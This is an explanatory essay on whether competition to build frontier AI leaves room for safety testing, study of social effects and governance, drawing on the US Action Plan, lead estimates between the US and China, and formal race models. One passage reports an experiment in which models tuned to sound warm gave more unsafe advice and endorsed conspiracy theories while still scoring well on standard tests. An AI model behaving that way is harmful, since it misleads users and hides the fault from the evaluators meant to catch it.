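# Whether racing to develop advanced AI is compatible with careful assessment and governance of its effects on society

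## What it means to race and to assess

A few companies and several governments are trying to obtain more capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do. Many of them also promise to study how AI affects jobs, health and decisions about people, and to keep its use within rules. Whether anyone can do both depends partly on facts and partly on what "race" and "assess" mean.

A race here means competition in which developers or countries gain from having more capable AI earlier than their rivals. The AI is general-purpose, meaning a single model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them are called frontier developers.

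### Companies and countries

Companies race for customers and capital. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released updates on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the story from CNBC in *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which includes an estimate that the companies are competing for $2.59 trillion of AI spending in 2026, 47% more than the year before. Private investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at close to $1 trillion each, and both are heading for stock market listings.

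Which company is ahead depends on the measure, so a company that fears falling behind may be reacting to one ranking among several. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs a common set of tests on competing models, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on 27 October with 58 points, one more than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46, and two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, each scored 32. But five companies, including Moonshot and Meta, each came first on at least one of the nine tests behind the index. The Chinese financial outlet 金融界 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that two Google models shared first place in mid-November on Arena, a site where users vote on models without knowing which is which.

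Countries race for economic power and strategic advantage. The main competitors are the United States and China, with the United States some months ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based in the United States. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Others have entered at a smaller scale. For example, a university in Abu Dhabi released a family of open models on the same day as GPT-6 Astra.

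*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes similar pressures against caution on firms and countries. A firm that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one. A country may hesitate over safety measures that slow its developers if it believes other countries will not adopt comparable ones. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, has been blunter in his own name. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told diplomats in September 2026 that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race".

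Competition between companies and competition between countries differ in who could end them. A government can impose a common rule, one that binds every competitor at once, on all the companies in its territory. No authority can impose one on the United States and China, so they would need an agreement that each finds in its own interest to keep. The two levels also interact, because a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to spare its own companies a common rule.

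*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats both levels as one risk, "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush AI into use for advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for the next five years over three rounds of anonymous consultation. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 5. Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they do now, the experts gave it on average a 16.6% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

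These are averaged opinions, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach than the human one. When the same panel assumed that governments and companies would take practical countermeasures, it still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. The panel judged the race dangerous, but also thought that practical measures could make it less so.

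### Testing a model, studying its effects, making rules

People often use "AI safety" or "responsible AI" for three activities that differ in who carries them out, when, and with what result.

Safety testing means checking a model, mostly before release, for dangerous abilities, misuse and unintended behaviour. In 2025, for example, several companies tested whether their new models could help a novice develop a biological weapon. They could not rule it out, and released the models with additional safeguards.

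Societal assessment is the study of how AI affects people and institutions once it is in use. For example, economists compare hiring across occupations before and after AI tools arrive. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues review shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Testing AI models alone could not have produced this finding, because it depends on how employers used them.

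Governance covers the laws, standards, audits and company rules that can change or stop what developers and users of AI do. One example is a law that requires developers to manage the risks of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Testing and assessment can reveal a fault in a model, but unless some rule attaches consequences to that finding, a company can publish it and release the model anyway.

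Testing a model before release is quicker than studying its effects on society, but it is a weak substitute, as one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite shows. Researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions, so the test results alone would not have revealed the change.

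A race also affects safety testing and societal assessment differently. Safety testing happens mostly inside the company before launch, so each additional week of testing delays the launch by a week. Societal assessment starts when the public begins using the system, and outsiders do much of it, often without access to the developer's usage data. It need not delay the launch, which makes it easy to promise, but the results may come too late to matter.

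### The problem of timing

That last difficulty predates AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, argued that attempts to steer a technology face what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but by the time the need is clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, 2025).

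Suppose a firm buys an AI tool to screen job applicants, and the tool marks down older people. In the first month the firm could easily drop it, but nobody has the data to show the fault. After three years the data exist, but by then the firm has let its recruiters go, rebuilt its procedures around the tool and signed a long contract, and its competitors have done the same. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that legal institutions are slow by design, so even a well-understood fault takes time to correct.

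For a government, the dilemma is when to act. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a discussion of a book on global AI governance, acting early is easy but uncertain, while waiting makes the risks clearer but harder to address.

Collingridge's remedy for the problem was to favour technologies that people can alter easily and to introduce them in small steps, so that mistakes do little damage and change happens roughly as fast as people learn from it. This requires keeping the steps small and leaving time between them, but competitors in a race gain by taking larger steps sooner.

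Bengio and colleagues call AI's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

Collingridge thought that acting early was easy, though it had to be done without knowing a technology's effects. In the evidence dilemma, acting early has drawbacks of its own, as the rules based on computing power show. Lawmakers chose the amount used in training as their measure because it had tracked ability fairly well. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time it answers, which a threshold on training does not count. The rule may therefore stay in force while becoming worse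 at identifying the most capable models.

Evidence about AI's effects on society emerges slowly, partly because researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, and because performance on tests is a poor predictor of behaviour in use. Developers also keep much of what they know to themselves, often for commercial reasons. A race strengthens those reasons, and so adds to the lack of knowledge that makes developers difficult to govern.

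A scientific panel of 40 experts convened by the United Nations (2026) said more starkly in July that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but may get clear evidence only when they can no longer make use of it. Bengio chairs one of the two bodies and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Neither body measures how long the evidence takes or when it becomes too late to act, and both times probably differ between a test for weapons knowledge and a study of wages.

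### How fast models arrive, and how many people use them

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days on average. In 2026 the interval has fallen to 18 days, according to a count by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026). From January to 22 September, the two companies released 14 flagship models and ten Chinese developers released at least 28. Across all twelve companies, that is roughly one every six days.

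Which releases count as flagships is a matter of judgement, and many of these are modest upgrades, so a single product line gives a more consistent measure of the pace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two months apart. That is still very short compared with the time needed for social research or for legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

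Customers switch models at a similar speed. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, and that most of the AI traffic runs on models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are largely software teams, who can presumably switch models more easily than a hospital or a ministry can. Even so, a year-long study of one model's effects on programmers would describe a tool that most of them had already stopped using, so its findings would be useful only to the extent that they apply to later models.

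The pace may rise further because AI now does part of the work of building AI. 新智元 cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude could lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the week in September was crowded because everyone was back from the summer holidays.

Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems and almost a billion people who use general-purpose AI in daily life. Both figures rest on evidence from before December 2025 and are now too low. Because of the same cut-off, the latest edition of their report, from February 2026, covers none of the 14 flagship models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the following months.

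### Three meanings of "compatible"

To say that racing is compatible with careful assessment and governance can mean three different things, and the sections that follow test all three.

Compatibility can mean that it is feasible to race and assess at the same time. This requires enough time, skill and access for tests and studies to deliver results while those results can still change a decision. It is not enough for both activities to be under way in the same year. A finding on hiring tools that appears after every employer has rebuilt its procedures counts against feasibility, however good the research.

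Compatibility can also mean that one competitor can both race and assess carefully without losing its place. Whether it can depends on the lead, which is the number of months a rival would need to match the front-runner's present ability. A developer three months ahead can spend one month on extra testing and still be first, but a developer level with its rival would lose its place unless the rival also paused or customers rewarded the care. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well these work in the long run.

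In the most demanding sense, racing and careful assessment are compatible only if the combination lasts when every competitor follows its own interest. A developer that could be cautious and stay competitive may still gain more by dropping caution, and once one does, the others have to reconsider. The formal models of races discussed later give the conditions under which this happens. Conversely, where no competitor could be cautious alone and stay competitive, a common rule with real penalties might make caution the best choice for each of them, provided that they can agree on the rule and check that the others obey it.

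## The case for developing fast while studying the effects

Supporters of fast development seldom treat assessment as something the race obliges them to give up. They argue that a country can build AI quickly, study its effects along the way, and end up better off than if it had waited. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. AI will bring large benefits, so delay costs lives and income.
2. A rival with a long lead in AI would be dangerous.
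3. The countries that lead in AI shape the standards that others follow.
4. Researchers can study AI's real effects only in systems that people use.

Proponents conclude that a country should develop and adopt AI fast while measuring the effects. The premises about benefits, rivals and standards are reasons to hurry. The premise about study is meant to show that hurrying can be responsible, because it implies that a country would learn little about AI's effects by keeping it out of use.

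### The Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest official version of this argument. It places the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. The administration expects AI to bring new drugs, materials and manufacturing methods. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain both economic and military advantages. The plan has three aims: to speed up innovation, partly by removing regulation; to build data centres and their power supply; and to have allies build on American technology while denying rivals advanced chips.

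The plan also contains promises to study the effects on workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and other agencies are to use data they already collect to analyse job creation, displacement and wages. A new AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor is to produce recurring analyses and work through scenarios in which AI has smaller or larger effects. According to the official announcement, *AI Workforce Hub*, 41 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Walmart, have promised to share data and insights, but it describes the hub's own work in the future tense.

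Other measures combine using AI with studying it. In "regulatory sandboxes", companies would try out AI tools under agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and share the data and results openly. The full text, listed in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also includes government tests of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and research into why models produce the outputs they do.

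The administration plans a good deal of testing and assessment but little governance, meaning rules that a finding could trigger. If the labour studies show that AI is displacing workers, it plans to respond with retraining. It also narrows the range of effects that officials should look for by instructing the National Institute of Standards and Technology to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

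### Strict tests for models, faster approval for drugs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a stricter version of the case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency. He argues that while the risks were still vague, detailed laws would probably have missed the ones that mattered. Anthropic had the same problem with its own voluntary rules, where requirements of little value could take up 95% of the compliance effort. He thinks the evidence changed in 2026, when an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

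Amodei now wants frontier models regulated somewhat like aircraft. Independent assessors would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Effects on jobs would not be grounds for blocking a model. To address these effects, he proposes better statistics, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, tax incentives for employers to keep staff, and long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

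For things that AI helps produce, Amodei worries more about slow regulation than missed risks. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume that many will fail or prove unsafe. He argues that the system will become backlogged if AI greatly increases the number of candidates, so regulators should decide now what it would take for an AI prediction to replace a slower step, such as toxicity studies in several animal species or part of the control group in a clinical trial.

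Strict rules for AI models are consistent with faster drug approval, because frontier models quickly bring unfamiliar dangers, while drug regulators have decades of experience with the dangers of drugs. But a regulator can trust an AI prediction only after comparing it with the results of ordinary trials, so the time saved may be modest at first. Amodei also has a commercial interest in faster adoption and in the controls on chip exports to China that he supports, although his testing rule would apply to Anthropic too.

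In a 2023 TIME article, Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who directs a research centre on AI risks, argued that people did not have to choose between AI progress, safety and democratic participation. They wanted governments to invest in beneficial uses of existing AI, fund research on making AI trustworthy, make oversight democratic, and monitor the development of new models.

Bengio and Privitera proposed far stricter monitoring than anything in the Action Plan. Governments would track who was using the chips needed to build AI, and only licensed developers could train the next generation of general-purpose models. Bengio and Privitera also wanted to make it easier to slow or pause some development worldwide if necessary. Their claim that progress is compatible with safety and democracy is therefore weaker than the claim that racing is. Much of the progress they had in mind would come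 from using existing models better, and none of it required beating a rival.

### Does faster development bring the benefits sooner?

The loss from delaying AI development depends on which step is holding up the benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capability, will set the pace at which AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they think the useful question is how to make trials faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where errors endanger people.

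Supporters of fast development largely agree about what limits AI's potential. The White House holds that it is less the supply of models than "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations. For sectors such as healthcare, it blames distrust, complex regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The last of these causes implies that some rules would speed up adoption, which is in tension with the way the White House's plan mostly treats regulation as an obstacle.

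Delaying frontier models can delay their benefits even where adoption is slow. If a better model would find a drug a month sooner, holding the model back for a month delays the drug by a month, whether the trials take one year or eight. The delay does no harm only where drug candidates are already waiting for scarce places in trials, or where hospitals and firms have yet to make full use of the models they have. Amodei expects such a backlog of candidates in medicine unless regulators reform. Better models may also shorten the later steps by finding drugs with larger effects, which need smaller trials. The harm from delay therefore varies by field, and estimating it requires evidence about trials and hospitals as well as models.

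Kapoor and colleagues expect capability to keep rising quickly, and they do not conclude that developers should slow down. They criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They accept that slowing change can allow more time to shape a technology, but their priorities are to reform institutions and make society more resilient. If they are right that adoption is the bottleneck, a government that worked hard on it could accept somewhat slower progress at the frontier and keep most of the benefits, though whether it could do so safely depends on its rivals.

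### How long is the American lead?

Amodei compares a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War marines, and a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen. He also fears that powerful AI could make autocratic repression permanent, so he wants democracies to lead. However, recent estimates put China less than one year behind.

The best-documented estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and judged the model to be about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's method comes from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's probability of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ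 − θ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard tests), then scored each model's ability on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about twelve, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek's in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

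By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. On a public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it committed itself to its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to report.

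Later estimates have moved in both directions. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed US models in performance by 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag for Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. But by late November the lag could be as long as nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

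These figures are hard to compare. A percentage gap does not convert into months, and it can shrink simply because the best models are approaching full marks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the era it was made in.

A single impressive release can also mislead. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks", according to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). The model ranked third in the world that month but ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found that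 it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. Its successor took 93 days to reach the level of one proprietary American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), and still trailed the best ones.

Most estimates that give the American lead over China in months put it between three and nine. They compare only released models, and American companies are keeping stronger ones internal, so the real lead may be longer. A lead of three to nine months gives American developers enough time to add some weeks of testing before a release, but not to wait for a two-year study of wages unless Chinese developers wait as well.

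### Copying from American models

A lead also shrinks if rivals can learn from the front-runner's products. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, which is cheaper than repeating the original research. ABC News reported that the US government accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", but the accusation doesn't establish how much of China's progress depends on copying.

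If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying American models, each new American release gives them a better model to copy. Releasing models faster would then do little to lengthen the American lead, and restricting access to the models would do more.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what would happen if the United States slowed down matters more for policy than the present gap does. The outcome depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and how much is derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. If the lead is eight months and American developers stand still for four, rivals who rely on their own research would cut the lead to four months, while rivals who rely on American outputs would run short of new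 material to copy and close less of the gap. Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of rival China more closely resembles, so today's lead is a poor guide to how cautious the United States can be without losing it.

TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先*, a Chinese analysis from early December, attributes China's earlier catching up to both engineering and distillation, and the renewed American lead partly to China's limited computing power and narrower access to American models' outputs. According to the analysis, the next stage of the competition will depend on AI that helps improve its successors, and China will need a self-sufficient research system. Restrictions on distillation might therefore protect the American lead for now but give China a stronger reason to do without American models.

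### Are the two countries in the same race?

Max Scott, a former US diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, rejects the comparison between AI development and the space race. He points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that the earlier contest had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon. AI improves continuously. The usual candidate for a finish line is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-like ability across a wide range of tasks, but researchers do not agree on how to define it.

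Scott's point undermines the hope of winning first and being careful afterwards. If winning means staying ahead indefinitely, the front-runner can never safely slow down. The point does not show that the race is imaginary, though, because competitors can still gain from being early in a race that has no end.

The two countries' aims also differ somewhat. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence describe American developers as using plentiful chips to push performance as far as possible, and Chinese developers as taking a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. China's leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but also for control of the risks. Being earlier is still an advantage in this race, but China may be competing for independence as much as for first place.

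Chinese experts tend to see the American debate as driven by fear of China. Chen (2026) collected their views in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* for the state-run *Global Times* in September, when some American AI leaders were calling for a slowdown. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, said Americans worry that slower development or tighter regulation would let China catch up even faster. As a result, he argued, containing China takes up attention that should go to safety and long-term risks. He added that a winner-takes-all approach makes common rules harder to build, and that governance should not become a tool to lock in one country's advantage. China has an obvious interest in this reading because American export controls are meant to hold it back.

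American supporters of the race reply that losing it would be worse. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and that the answer was guardrails. House Speaker Mike Johnson also accepted the need for guardrails, but called losing America's edge to China a threat to national security. Amodei answers the charge of locking in an advantage by proposing a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Any country that met its standards could join, and ideally all would. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition that seems aimed at governments like China's.

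The argument that America cannot slow down because China will not has also weakened, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke cites an analysis in which only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes outside evaluations, Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering AI's full life cycle. Thorbecke doubts that these steps will be enough, but they do suggest that Chinese developers respond to pressures other than the race.

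### Setting standards and learning from use

The claim that leaders shape standards is only partly true. The European Union has influenced data protection far beyond its borders without leading in technology, and Scott notes that it hopes to set a global benchmark for AI safety in the same way. Technical standards spread through use, which depends on price and openness as well as capability. The White House thinks that openly available models could become global standards in some areas. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Much of the world could therefore build on one country's models even if another country's were more capable.

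The strongest of the four claims is that researchers can study AI's real effects only when people are using it. The early evidence on hiring showed that much depends on how employers use a model. Some people therefore have to use a system before anyone can study its effects, but it does not follow that nearly everyone should use it as soon as possible.

Rapid adoption can make the effects harder to measure. To learn what a hiring tool does, economists need to compare employers that use it with similar employers that don't. The Action Plan calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry, which would leave few employers without the tool. Sandboxes and staged introductions would preserve the comparison and fit Collingridge's advice to proceed in small steps. But they would also slow adoption, so companies that fear losing customers to a faster competitor have a reason to refuse them.

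## How competition changes the caution developers choose

How strongly competition discourages caution depends on how many rivals a company has, how close the race is and what winning is worth. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of AI races to study these effects. The models' inputs are mostly assumptions, so they cannot predict what any company will do, but they show which features of a race encourage developers to take risks and which remedies would change their incentives.

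### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

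Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a rival's winning, so the cut gains it εse/μ on average. But there is a 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an average loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), where the team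 stops cutting. If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety, s = 1. When s is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves the safety each one chooses.

If all the teams can see each other's capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety is Δ/e (again up to 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it took any more care, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The strongest team can therefore be only as cautious as its lead allows, and it takes no precautions if it is level with its rival.

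With μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity usually raise the risk, and so, more surprisingly, does more knowledge of teams' capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind knows it could lose the race by being cautious, while a team that knows no one's capability, including its own, might be taking a risk for no benefit. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams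 that know only their own.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors by different reasoning. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

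They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects to lose from achieving the goal. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda told UChicago News that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was competing, so "they may as well participate" and hope to win. That could explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology, but so could a belief that they can manage the risk. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan raises the same puzzle about the United States and China, and models it as a contest in which each moves early to pre-empt the other.

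### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the pressure on developers to hurry. Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. The risk of catastrophe increases with capability and with the speed of progress, and decreases as safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all of them.

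Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, but it also means spending longer with dangerous systems. Gan calls the net benefit V, the value of a month. If V is 1%, taking one more month reduces the cumulative hazard H by 0.01, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In a race, a developer accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols on the right, with Gan's values, are:

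- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or what it costs to receive the same reward a month later, here 0.25%.
- κ is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ. At κ = 0.075, a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π (not the number 3.14) is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, here 0.50.

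The formula comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by waiting. It loses r because its reward comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of the prize falls. Waiting removes only V/N of hazard, since the developer is responsible for one Nth of the industry's total. The developer therefore waits if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and multiplying both sides by N gives the condition above.

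For three developers, Nr is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.50 = 7.5%. A developer in the race will therefore wait a month only if the delay cuts the hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points, which Gan rounds to 8.3. Under a common rule, all three slow down together, so none loses ground to the others, and the industry counts the whole reduction in hazard. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever V is at least r, or 0.25%, which is one thirty-third of the threshold in a race.

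In Gan's calculations, three racing developers take 18 months to get through the takeoff period, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the developers themselves, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most a year, the probability is still 47%.

Gan chose these inputs rather than estimating them from data. The 18 months, the 75% and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize, then set κ so that racing developers would put exactly half of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to explain a race this fast, but it cannot show that competition causes one.

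The results depend heavily on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the hurdle in a race falls to 1.7%, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, and the rule reduces the risk from 25% to 4%. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would make developers go even faster. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, but the questions were not about a full-speed takeoff, where the risk should be higher.

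The share of the danger that comes from the contest itself is also uncertain. If Gan removes the prize for speed first, 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each developer count all the hazard it causes, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other's effects, so neither percentage is the true share. A policy that weakened the contest would help most where developers also ignored most of the harm they could do to others.

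### Audits, restraint and open publication

Gan then tries several remedies. The table shows how much computing power goes into capability research under each, and the resulting probability of catastrophe.

| Arrangement | Share for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| One developer almost stops, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
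| All put 25% into safety but still race | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 6% |

The third row represents audits without a speed limit, such as those in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. Gan assumes that such audits make every developer spend five times as much on safety, which lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points. But development then becomes less dangerous at any given speed, so developers speed up and lose part of the benefit. If audits instead make safety research more productive, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Gan does not model audits that can stop a release, which would work partly as a speed limit.

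In a model with three developers, when one restrains itself, the other two slow down somewhat, and the industry achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If the prize is small, however, modest restraint by one developer makes the others speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm's restraint. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In both models, each firm still has a reason to prefer a rule that also binds its rivals, so a company that calls for regulation may be both sincere and self-interested.

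Restricting resources is a less reliable remedy. The research Bueno de Mesquita described to UChicago News found that limits on computing power can backfire. When there are few competitors, giving each more resources may let them devote more to safety as well as speed.

In Gan's model, developers slow to the same pace as under a common rule if they all publish their findings about capability immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research also advances all the others, so each bears the full hazard its work creates. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because learning how capable a rival is does not remove the rival's lead, as receiving its methods would.

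No developer comes close to this ideal. Delaying publication restores part of the head start, and developers have a reason to keep their best research private. Published methods also reach foreign rivals, a point Gan leaves out. Rivals can already learn from a developer's products through distillation, so few developers would willingly give away the research behind those products.

### When rivals can hold each other back

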